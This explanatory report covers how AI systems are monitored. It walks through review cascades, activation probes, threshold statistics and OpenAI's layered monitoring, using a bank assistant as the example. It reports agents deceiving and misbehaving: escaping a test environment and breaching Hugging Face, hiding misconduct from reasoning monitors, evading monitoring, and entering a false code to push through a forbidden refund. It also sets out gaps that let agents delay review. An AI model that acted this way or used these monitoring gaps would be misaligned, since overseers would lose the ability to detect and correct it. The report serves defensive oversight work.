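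False alarms are a common problem. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises a study in which GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, caught about 98 per cent of reward hacking in agents' logs. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. There were three false alarms for every two real catches. Reviewers also caught 71 to 81 per cent of artificial cases in which a model deliberately underperformed.

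At the bank, many false alarms would come from missing context. A reviewer that reads only today's chat will flag a refund that an employee approved by phone yesterday. The reviewer can also miss real problems if it accepts the assistant's claims as fact, such as "as the branch confirmed". Giving the reviewer access to the bank's records helps with both errors, but each extra lookup makes the review slower and more expensive.

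OpenAI found that its monitors caught significantly more cases when they used its GPT-5.6 Sol model than when they used the related Terra and Luna models, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the company's monitoring. OpenAI doesn't give the detection rates in its post, but it attributes part of the difference to instructions it had tuned for Sol. A bank that switches its reviewer to a newer model should therefore expect to revise the instructions.

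Reviewing long records can be expensive. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an AI safety research group, investigated and had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR spent roughly $400,000 having AI do much of the reading. They add that METR's report left doubts about whether the AI had described the agents' conduct correctly. People can partly address this problem by rechecking a random sample of the AI reviewer's verdicts, including cases where it found nothing wrong.

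A reviewer model can take seconds to check a short conversation and much longer to do a full investigation. A customer can wait ten seconds for a refund, so a bank can hold the payment until the review is finished. The bank can't delay every sentence of a chat that long, so most reviews of text will come after the customer has read it.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A reviewer can find information there that is missing from the final output. For example, a model may enter the code "bank error" in the tool call for a forbidden refund, and its reply to the customer may be polite and otherwise correct. If its reasoning includes "the policy doesn't cover this, but the bank error code will go through", the reviewer has evidence that the entry is false.

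The model's reasoning isn't a reliable record of how it reached its output, and training can make it less reliable. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results and adjust it so that it earns more reward. If they lower the reward whenever the reasoning reveals misconduct, the model can learn to continue the misconduct without revealing it in its reasoning. OpenAI observed this effect in earlier research. According to Diario TI, the company now leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample sets off a monitor, and keeps the sample in training. The monitoring runs alongside the training without delaying it. Leaving the reward unchanged protects the reasoning as evidence, but OpenAI gives up the most direct way of training out the behaviour it has found.

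OpenAI has reported that written reasoning is less reliable evidence in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September 2026, because advanced models have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. The post concludes that monitoring reasoning has, or soon will have, little value left where it matters most. Results from "some tests" can't support a conclusion that broad. The post also accepts that reviewers can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they read the actions together with the reasoning.

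The bank can treat incriminating reasoning as good evidence of a problem, but innocent reasoning is only weak evidence that there isn't one. The bank should also ask its supplier how much of the reasoning it will receive, because some companies give customers only a summary or nothing.

### Combining cheap and costly checks

Reviewing all of the bank's traffic with a second language model would be expensive. A cascade avoids this by scoring every response with a cheap check and passing only the suspicious ones to a more expensive check. The cheap check can be very sensitive because a false alarm only triggers another check, which the customer usually doesn't notice. Cunningham and colleagues give the same reason for using smaller, weaker models in the first stage of their system.

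If N is the number of responses, c₁ the price of the cheap check, c₂ the price of the costly one and p the share of responses that the cheap check passes on, the total is

cost = N × (c₁ + p × c₂).

Suppose a classifier costs the bank a hundredth of a cent per response and a reviewer model costs one cent. Reviewing all one million responses would cost $10,000 a day. If the classifier sends 2 per cent of responses to the reviewer model, the bank pays $100 for the classifier and $200 for 20,000 reviews, a total of $300. If it sends 10 per cent, the total is $1,100, about a ninth of the $10,000.

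The saving means that the cascade catches fewer unsafe responses than the reviewer would alone. Suppose that 100 responses a day are unsafe, the classifier sends 95 of them to the reviewer, and the reviewer recognises 90 per cent of the unsafe responses it reads. The cascade then catches about 85, whereas the reviewer alone would have caught 90. A better reviewer would not catch the five that the classifier missed, because they never reach it.

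False alarms fall much further. A reviewer that wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe responses would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day on the full traffic, but only about 200 on the 20,000 responses it gets in the cascade. The real figure would probably be higher than 200, because the classifier passes on the confusing cases, which are harder for the reviewer too.

Anthropic's figures fit this formula well. In the design with two language-model classifiers, the small one used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on roughly 10 per cent of traffic. If the small one uses 1 unit per exchange, the total is 1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3 units, so the small classifier accounts for 77 per cent of the compute, the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Reducing the large classifier's compute would therefore have saved little. Anthropic replaced the small one with a probe, a tiny classifier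 that takes as input numbers the monitored model has already computed and so needs almost no extra compute. The probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of traffic, which brings the total to 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units, about an eighth of 1.3. This is also in line with the published figure.

Only part of Anthropic's reduction in compute came from the cascade. Replacing the single exchange classifier with the pair cut compute by a factor of 5.4, but the updated large classifier alone accounted for a threefold reduction, partly through more efficient software.

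The bank can check refunds differently from ordinary conversation. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend more monitoring where the stakes are higher, and complain that engineering budgets usually determine the amount instead. If the assistant proposes 5,000 refunds a day, reviewing them all costs $50 a day. At that price the bank should send every refund straight to the reviewer, whatever the classifier's score, and keep the cascade for ordinary conversation.

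### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI monitors its models inside the company, where they write code, run experiments and take part in tests. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the version of the monitoring system in use until 21 July 2026, which centred on a reviewer model. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that between 75 and 94 per cent of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring.

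OpenAI's monitoring had gaps that a better reviewer model would not have fixed. Diario TI reports that from May to July about 10 per cent of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed. The system failed to check the points at which an agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more text. The monitor also ran only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could delay review indefinitely. OpenAI ran no such monitors on the internal cybersecurity tests in which the Hugging Face incident began.

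OpenAI then added checks that use less compute and run before the existing ones. By August, according to SecurityWeek, classifiers were reading the model's internal activity at every token and passing anomalies to automated investigators. On 29 October, OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which describes a system of four layers, numbered from 0, followed by a human response.

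| Layer | What does the checking | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activations |
| 1 | Reviewer model | Recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use |
| 2 | Investigative agents for security and for alignment | The agent's full history and the purpose of the test; they can also run code in isolation |
| 3 | Automated investigation, for sensitive work only | The transcript compared with network logs, system records and earlier incidents |

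OpenAI has tuned the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. It also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the traffic that the probes did not flag, because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

The bank could copy this. In the $300 cascade, 980,000 responses a day go unflagged, so a 5 per cent sample would add 49,000 reviews, at a cost of $490, and about 490 false alarms. The classifier misses five failures a day, and the sample would include one of them about every four days, which is very poor value as a way of catching known failures. But if the assistant developed a new fault that the classifier could not detect, and it occurred 40 times a day, the sample would contain about two cases daily and the bank would learn of the fault within a day or so. A smaller sample, perhaps 0.5 per cent, would cost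 $49 and take a few days longer.

Reinforcement learning of OpenAI's most advanced models and all internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go directly to the reviewer. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. Presumably they would flag so much of this traffic that filtering would save the reviewer little work. The reviewer checks this work at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work, which covers the point that the older system missed. OpenAI is also moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart, so that a busy agent cannot go hours without review.

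When the reviewer flags something, the security investigator looks for incidents that need intervention, such as an agent that has left its isolated environment. The alignment investigator looks for conduct that deserves study even if it poses no immediate danger. For internal Codex use, tests and reinforcement learning, evidence from outside the transcript then helps the system decide whether to alert a person. Comparing the transcript with this evidence is useful because an agent's account of what it did may be wrong, and a network log does not depend on that account. When work skips layer 3, the security investigator can alert staff directly.

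OpenAI monitors much more than it used to. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and every test of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, along with most work by models it judges more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. Where OpenAI has switched on paging, urgent alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes.

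But false alarms limit how many of these monitoring alerts can page a person. Diario TI reports that only alerts from training the most advanced models can page someone at any hour. Alerts from other work page staff during office hours, and OpenAI has switched paging off for internal Codex traffic. An alert there might therefore go unread for some time, even though the company reviews all of that traffic. These details come from OpenAI's own description, and METR and Redwood Research did not evaluate the October system.

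A version of the system also covers some outside customers, but only when a model above OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity uses tools. It can pause the conversation, and business customers can arrange to receive alerts automatically, but it does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff. Diario TI reports that it covers requests with tools through one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, the Responses API, but not through another, Chat Completions. If the bank had built its assistant on Chat Completions, it would get no alerts from this system and would have to rely on its own checks.

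## Monitoring the model's internal activations

If the bank runs the assistant on its own servers, it has the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and can read the activations that the model computes for every token, as well as the text. A bank that rents its model through a supplier's interface normally receives only text, so it depends on the supplier to check the activations.

The main advantage of monitoring activations is that it takes little compute, as with the probe in Anthropic's cascade. A detector can also estimate whether a customer's request is dangerous as soon as the model has read it, before the model has written a word.

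### A range for each neuron

A neuron is one unit of the network, and its activation is a single number. The simplest monitor records each neuron's lowest and highest activation on known-good data and flags any activation outside that range. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) used this method to detect when an image classifier was shown a kind of object missing from its training data. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to label a horse as one or the other, and often does so with high confidence.

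They ran the trained network over its training images, kept the ones it had classified correctly, and recorded the activations in a layer near the output. For each class they then noted the minimum and maximum of every neuron. With two neurons the ranges form a rectangle, and with more they form a box. In the paper's worked example, five inputs of one class give these values:

- first neuron: 0.02, 0.04, 0, 0, 0
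- second neuron: 0.33, 0.30, 0.27, 0.30, 0.39

The box runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. If the network assigns a new input to this class, the monitor accepts values of 0.03 and 0.35 but rejects 0.10 and 0.35, because 0.10 is out of range. It also accepts 0.04 and 0.39, although no training input had both neurons at their highest values. To reduce such empty corners, Henzinger and colleagues split each class into clusters and drew a separate box around each cluster.

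A box needs no examples of failure and stores only a minimum and maximum for each neuron, but it raises too many false alarms when it covers the thousands of neurons in a language model. Suppose the bank records 4,000 neurons at the last token of 1,999 good responses. When another good response arrives, each neuron has a 2 in 2,000 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum. If the neurons varied independently, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.999^4,000, or about 98 per cent. Real neurons tend to vary together, which lowers the figure, but the bank would probably still have to widen the ranges so far that the box would detect very few failures.

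Another early monitor, by Cheng and colleagues, recorded which neurons were active rather than their values, and worked only for layers with few neurons. Dario and colleagues list box monitors alongside newer detectors that measure distance or density, and hybrids that combine a box with a bell-shaped model of normal values. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all turned to probes to monitor language models.

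### Distance from the training data

Because a box checks each neuron separately, it misses unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how neurons vary together:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here x is the list of activations for a new input, μ is their average on the reference data, and Σ is a table of how much each neuron varies and how closely it follows the others. Suppose two neurons both average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and normally rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.9). An input with the values 6 and 6 is at a distance of about 1.0, while an input with 6 and 4 is at a distance of about 4.5. A box would accept both inputs because none of these values is unusual on its own.

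The formula works best when normal data forms a single cluster. The bank's conversations probably form several, for fees, cards and loans. A nearest-neighbour detector handles several clusters better because it measures how far a new input lies from the closest stored examples, but it has to keep those examples and search them for each new input.

The bank doesn't have the text on which its supplier trained the model, so it would measure distance from its own tested conversations instead. Dario and colleagues distinguish changes in the form of the data, such as different lighting in a photograph, from changes in its content, such as a new kind of object. At the bank, customers might start dictating their messages without punctuation or asking about mortgages. Either change could increase the distance, and the bank can't tell from the distance alone which has happened or whether the assistant's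 answer is wrong. The distance is more useful for spotting conversations outside the operational design domain. Researchers designed most of these detectors for image classification, so their results are weak evidence of how well the detectors would work on chat.

### Linear probes

A linear probe learns what to look for from examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

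s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

The x values are activations. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b. For example, activations of 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2 and a constant of −2, give a sum of 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.6 − 2 = 0.7 and a signal of 0.67. With a threshold of 0.70, the monitor would not raise an alarm. If the third activation were 1.0, the signal would be 0.79 and the monitor would raise an alarm. A real probe has thousands of weights, far fewer than the billions in a language model.

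Every token has its own activations, so a probe also needs a rule for combining them across tokens. The choice of rule mattered a great deal in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 language model. They trained the probes on activations from a layer halfway through the model, using prompts and conversations of ordinary length. They then tested the probes on different material, including prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. For comparison, they had Gemini models classify the same prompts by reading the text.

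| | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Probe the team selected | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms:** ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| **False alarms:** harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| **False alarms:** very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| **Missed:** short attack requests | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| **Missed:** attack requests in very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
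| **Missed:** conversations that gradually become attacks | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| **Combined error on all tests** | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The averaged probe misses nearly every attack request in a long prompt because the harmless tokens dominate the average. Suppose an attack request takes up 20 tokens that score 5 each, and every harmless token scores −1. The average is 2 in a 40-token prompt but barely above −1 in a 900,000-token prompt. Using the highest score instead avoids this, but any of the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a long prompt can then produce a stray high score, and one probe of this type flagged 44 per cent of the long harmless prompts. The selected probe first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it is no longer strictly linear. It then takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one. Training a probe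 directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

The linear column may slightly understate how well linear probes can perform. On other data, the team's linear probe did clearly worse than a standard one from earlier research. The team attributes this to training software tuned for larger probes. But the dilution would affect any probe that takes a plain average.

The probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. According to the paper's text, one probe outperforms all of these classifiers, but in the results table Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro do slightly better than every probe. The uncertainty is large enough that the order may mean little. The combined error also weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so an operator who weights them differently could get a different ranking.

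A cascade with two thresholds did best. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and Flash reads only the cases in between. The cascade sent 8 per cent of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than either detector alone, though again with wide uncertainty. The bank's cascade sends every suspicious response to the reviewer, which is safer for customers because a probe that blocks high scores without review will sometimes block a harmless request. At a false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent, a probe on the bank's million daily responses would raise 7,000 false alarms a day.

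This work informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini's public products. The work covers only what users send to the model, so it gives no error rates for probes that check a model's replies or payments.

### Why activations help when they add no information

Activations can reveal something that the text never states, such as that the assistant is about to refuse a request. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows why they still contain no information that the text lacks when the monitor can read everything the model has read.

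Let O be that text, A the activations, and Y the fact that the monitor should predict. A fixed model computes its activations from the text by a fixed rule, A = f(O). Anyone with the text and the model can calculate them again, so

I(Y; A | O) = 0.

Someone who already has O learns nothing more about Y from A. Any detector h that reads activations has an equivalent that reads text, h(f(O)), which runs a copy of the model on the text and applies h to the resulting activations.

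That equivalent takes as much compute as running the model a second time. A probe adds little compute because the monitored model has already done this work. A small text classifier would have to use its own labelled examples to learn distinctions that the large model already draws. On a model with seven billion weights, Gao found that recording one layer added no measurable delay to a single request, and 0.067 per cent when the model handled eight at once. These figures exclude the probe's own arithmetic, which is small.

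The practical gain from using activation probes instead of text detectors varies. In one of Gao's tests, detectors predicted whether a small model would refuse a request. On 762 requests absent from the training data, a text detector caught 62 per cent of the refusals, with false alarms on 3.3 per cent of the other requests. An activation probe caught 71 per cent, with false alarms on 1.8 per cent. In another test, detectors predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. At the strictest setting, the main text detector and the main probe each caught two of 38 cases, and a second probe caught none, although it ranked the cases well overall.

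The argument fails if the text detector receives less text than the model did. A classifier that receives only the customer's latest message lacks the earlier conversation and the bank's standing instructions, which both affect the activations. A probe then has extra information, although the bank could instead give the classifier the missing text.

### Holding an activation within its range

A monitor can also correct an activation instead of raising an alarm. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis*, using a measure of how closely a model is behaving like its usual helpful self.

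Researchers had three open models answer 240 questions while playing 275 roles, such as an analyst, a ghost or a trickster, and also without a role. They subtracted the average activations in the roles from the average without one, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis is a single number, and a low number means the model has moved towards some other character. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near their usual position when users asked for help with code or writing, but drifted away when users confided emotional distress or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one such conversation, a model encouraged suicidal thoughts.

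The correction, activation capping, sets a minimum position τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length one, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it. If τ is 4 and the position is 6, the minimum in the formula is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 1.5, the minimum is −2.5, so the formula adds 2.5 along the axis and brings the position up to 4. The rest of the activations stay the same. The correction runs at every token and had to cover several neighbouring layers at once to have a useful effect.

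Lu and colleagues tested capping on two of the models with 1,100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by giving the model a persona. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and a few rose slightly.

This is a large effect, but many of the prompts still worked. Without capping, they succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and reducing even the lowest rate by 60 per cent leaves 26 per cent. The team also chose the layers and the minimum by comparing results on these same tests, so the figures may somewhat overstate the effect. None of the models was among the most capable of its time, and none used written reasoning.

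The minimum is also stricter than "normal range" suggests. It is roughly the average position of an ordinary assistant response, so capping presumably adjusts many harmless responses too. It may adjust even more in other languages, since *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that minimums set on English text do not transfer. If a model's usual position in Portuguese is below the English minimum, capping will alter normal Portuguese answers.

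Capping alone doesn't alert anyone, so a bank that used it should log how often and how far it moves the activations. A sudden increase could mean that customers are trying to manipulate the assistant or that the minimum no longer fits the traffic.

### Unusual but harmless, normal but harmful

An activation outside its range is weak evidence of harm. Lu and colleagues found that playing an angel moved a model's activations about as far from their usual position as playing a demon did, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across all the roles, the position in one turn correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers in the next. A customer who asks the bank's assistant to talk like a pirate while explaining overdrafts might shift its activations a long way without any risk to the bank.

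The opposite error is harder to notice. If the fee list in the assistant's instructions is out of date, the assistant quotes the old fee just as it would quote a correct one, so its activations give no sign of a mistake. The same applies when a customer lies convincingly about a promise from the branch. Activations reflect what the model has read and computed, so the bank has to check the answer against its own records to find out whether it is true.

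### When the model changes

A probe is trained on the activations of one version of a model. If the bank updates the model and keeps the old probe, the probe will still produce scores between 0 and 1, but they may no longer mean the same thing.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often model updates degrade activation probes. He trained linear probes on two small open models and tested the unchanged probes after twelve kinds of update. He measured their performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe example above a random safe one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. He counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a large drop, and a probe with an AUC below 0.70 as unusable.

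Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did little damage to the probes. Their performance dropped by a large amount in about 2 per cent of 840 cases, and none became unusable. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, did much more damage. Large drops occurred in 43 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the method, and about one probe in seven became unusable.

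The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, large drops occurred in 57 per cent of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8 per cent for the most stable type. This is a problem for banks, which would want a probe for leaked customer data. AUC can also understate the loss. For probes that detect harmful requests, the median fall in AUC was 0.024, but the median detection rate at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

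In most cases the updated model's activations still separated safe from unsafe examples, but along a slightly different direction. Duan repaired the probes without new labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new versions, fitted a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the original probes to the result. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, though recovering just half of the lost AUC counted as success. The personal-information probes returned almost exactly to their original level.

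The repair needs activations from the old version, so the bank should record them on a fixed set of prompts before it switches. It should also test the repaired probe on labelled cases, since the mapping may not work as well on a larger model. If the supplier replaces the model with one of a different design, the layers no longer correspond, and the bank will probably have to train a new probe. It should keep the text of its labelled examples, not only their activations, so that it can run them through any model.

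## Choosing the threshold for an alarm

The bank has to decide how high a score from its probe, classifier or reviewer model must be to raise an alarm. Even a strict threshold can produce mostly false alarms, because unsafe responses are rare.

### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose 0.1 per cent of the assistant's responses are unsafe, counting wrong answers about products as well as forbidden refunds. This share is the base rate. Suppose also that at the bank's threshold of 0.70, the detector catches 90 per cent of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe ones. Of the day's million responses, 1,000 are unsafe, and the monitor catches 900 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 safe responses, so only about 8 per cent of the day's 10,890 alarms are real.

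Statisticians call this share the precision. For a base rate π, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f,

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

When failures are rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. If the detector caught every unsafe response, precision would rise only to 9 per cent. If it still caught 90 per cent of them but flagged only 0.1 per cent of safe responses, precision would rise to 47 per cent.

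People often forget to allow for the base rate, which psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a detector that correctly classifies 90 per cent of malicious queries and 90 per cent of harmless ones. If 8 per cent of queries are malicious, only 44 per cent of its alarms are real. The paper also tests whether language models can predict from a plan's early, innocent-looking steps whether it will end in an unethical act. Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, missed 14 per cent of the unethical plans, and at a base rate of 8 per cent only 35 per cent of its alarms would be real. These figures imply that it flagged about 14 per cent of the ethical plans. At the bank's base rate, fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms would be real.

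In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31 per cent of the unethical plans. A detector can raise no false alarms in a test and still raise many in use. One with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent could raise none on 1,000 ethical plans, but at the bank it would raise about 3,000 a day.

The formula is simpler when written as odds:

real alarms : false alarms = (π / (1 − π)) × (d / f).

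For the bank this is (1/999) × 90, or about one real alarm to eleven false ones. Only the first factor depends on how rare failures are, so ranking detectors by d/f gives the same order at any base rate. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of language models that check citations, draws the same conclusion. It calculates that if 2 per cent of references are bad, about 24 of every 25 references GPT-5.1 flags would be false alarms. By the formula, GPT-5.1 was only about twice as likely to flag a bad reference as a good one. The bank can therefore compare detectors on a test set that is half unsafe, but it has to calculate precision from its own base rate.

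The bank can estimate the base rate from the alarms that employees review. Suppose 8.3 per cent of alarms turn out to be real, alarms make up 1.089 per cent of responses, and the detector catches 90 per cent of unsafe responses. The base rate is then 0.083 × 0.01089 / 0.9, or about 0.1 per cent. The detection rate is the doubtful number because it comes from tests. If the detector catches only 45 per cent in live use, unsafe responses are twice as common as the bank estimates.

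### What a lower threshold costs

The table gives invented results for one detector at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 97% | 5% | 970 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 0.70 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 41% |
| 0.97 | 40% | 0.01% | 400 | 100 | 80% |

If the bank lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70, it catches 200 more unsafe responses and raises 8,991 more false alarms, about 45 for each extra catch. Only 2 per cent of the added alarms are real. Overall precision at 0.70 is higher, at 8 per cent, because it includes the easy cases that the 0.90 threshold would also have caught.

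The change is therefore worth making only if a missed failure costs the bank more than 45 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $3 of an employee's time, the bank shouldn't pay $135 to stop a forbidden refund of $35, but it might well pay that much to stop the assistant from showing a customer somebody else's account. The bank therefore has a good reason to set a separate threshold for each limit.

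Gao describes this weighing of costs and benefits, but uses a simpler method in the experiments, which is to fix the share of false alarms the operator can accept and then catch as many failures as possible within that limit. Most research on monitors works this way, probably because few organisations can put a price on a missed failure. The number of alarms employees can handle also limits the choice of threshold.

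### The alarm unit

The rates so far are per response, but an employee who reviews an alarm has to read the conversation. If each check has a false-alarm rate p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each check has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 per cent after five checks, 40 per cent after ten and 64 per cent after twenty. To keep that chance at 5 per cent over a conversation of ten responses, the bank would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5 per cent per response.

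Real checks are rarely independent. A customer who writes in an unusual style may raise every score in the conversation, so false alarms cluster in a few conversations and the rate per conversation is lower than 40 per cent. Gao points out that for ten checks at 5 per cent, the rate can be anywhere from 5 per cent, if the false alarms always occur together, to 50 per cent, if they never do. The bank can't find its own rate within this range by testing more single responses.

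The bank can avoid the problem by giving each conversation one score, the highest that any of its responses received. A conversation sets off an alarm exactly when this maximum exceeds the threshold. If the bank chooses its threshold from the maximums of past conversations, it doesn't need to know how the scores within a conversation are related.

A conversation may still be too small a unit. If the assistant retries a failed refund three times, or a customer opens a new chat about the same fee, the employee may have to handle several alarms about one problem. In these cases, the bank should use the highest score across the whole task.

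Using the maximum also gives long conversations a disproportionate share of false alarms, so at the bank, customers with complicated problems would face unnecessary holds most often. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect within single responses. Probes trained to detect when a language model falls into a loop and repeats itself until it runs out of space flagged more of a healthy response the longer it ran.

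### Two rules for setting the threshold

To set a threshold, the bank needs a calibration set, meaning labelled conversations that it did not use to train the detector. It draws 500 safe conversations from recent traffic, finds the highest score in each and sorts the results. If it set the threshold so that exactly 5 per cent of these conversations exceeded it, the live false-alarm rate could easily be above 5 per cent, because another 500 conversations would have given a slightly different threshold. Schirmer and colleagues give two rules that allow for this, which differ in how much they protect against an unlucky sample.

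Their first rule controls the false-alarm rate on average. It accepts a threshold λ if

(n / (n + 1)) × R̂(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where n is the number of safe calibration sequences, R̂(λ) is the share of them that the threshold flags, and ε is the target. If the threshold flags k sequences, then R̂(λ) = k/n and the condition becomes

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

The numerator includes an extra 1 to count the next live conversation as if the monitor had flagged it. With 500 sequences and a target of 5 per cent, k can be at most 24, which gives 25/501, or 4.99 per cent. A k of 25 would give 26/501, or 5.19 per cent. The bank therefore sets the threshold at the 25th highest score and raises an alarm only for scores above it.

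This rule guarantees that the rate is at most 5 per cent on average over all the calibration sets the bank might have drawn. But the bank draws only one set, and the true rate for its threshold will be above 5 per cent in about 47 per cent of cases and above about 6.7 per cent in one case in twenty.

The second rule controls the rate with high probability:

P(R(λ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here R(λ) is the true false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold, and δ is the largest chance of an unlucky calibration set that the bank will tolerate, such as 5 per cent. For each threshold, the rule calculates an upper confidence bound on the true rate and accepts the threshold only if the bound is at most ε.

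Since a conversation either sets off an alarm or doesn't, the exact bound comes from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The bank may flag the largest number k for which

P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ k) ≤ δ.

If the true rate were 5 per cent, 500 safe conversations would produce 16 or fewer alarms only 3.4 per cent of the time, and 17 or fewer 5.6 per cent of the time. With δ at 5 per cent, the limit is therefore 16 flagged conversations instead of 24, and the threshold moves up to the 17th highest score. Schirmer and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, a more general formula that would allow only 14.

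This protection lowers the detection rate. With 16 flagged conversations, the actual false-alarm rate will average about 3.4 per cent, so the bank raises fewer alarms than its target would allow. Schirmer and colleagues recommend the high-probability rule where a single violation would be serious and there are enough calibration cases. Control on average seems sufficient for refund alarms, where a rate of 6 per cent instead of 5 makes a few more customers wait. If an alarm shut down the whole assistant, the stricter rule would be worth the lower detection rate.

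### How many labelled cases are enough

The high-probability rule can't work at all with too few cases. The strictest useful threshold is the highest score in the calibration set, which flags none of the calibration cases. If the true false-alarm rate were α, the chance of seeing no alarms in n independent safe cases would be (1 − α)ⁿ. This has to be no greater than δ, which gives

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

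Setting a threshold with 95 per cent confidence requires at least 59 safe cases for a 5 per cent false-alarm target and 299 for a 1 per cent target. With fewer cases, *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold to infinity, which prevents all alarms, including false ones.

| Target false-alarm rate | Flagged cases allowed out of 500, on average | Flagged cases allowed out of 500, with 95% confidence | Smallest set, on average | Smallest set, with 95% confidence |
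|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 38 | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 24 | 16 | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 4 | 1 | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | Too few cases | Too few cases | 999 | 2,995 |

The bank shouldn't settle for the minimum, because a threshold at the highest safe score will miss many failures. A single odd conversation can also determine that score.

Safe conversations are easy to find. If the million daily responses come in conversations of ten, and each unsafe response is in a different conversation, about 1 per cent of conversations are unsafe. A random sample of 500 unlabelled conversations would include about five unsafe ones. If the bank treated them all as safe, the unsafe ones could account for five of the 24 alarms that the average rule allows. The threshold would then be somewhat too high, so the false-alarm rate would stay within its target but the monitor would catch fewer unsafe conversations. With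 a target of 0.1 per cent, the unsafe conversations would outnumber the alarms allowed, and the bank would have to label the highest-scoring conversations.

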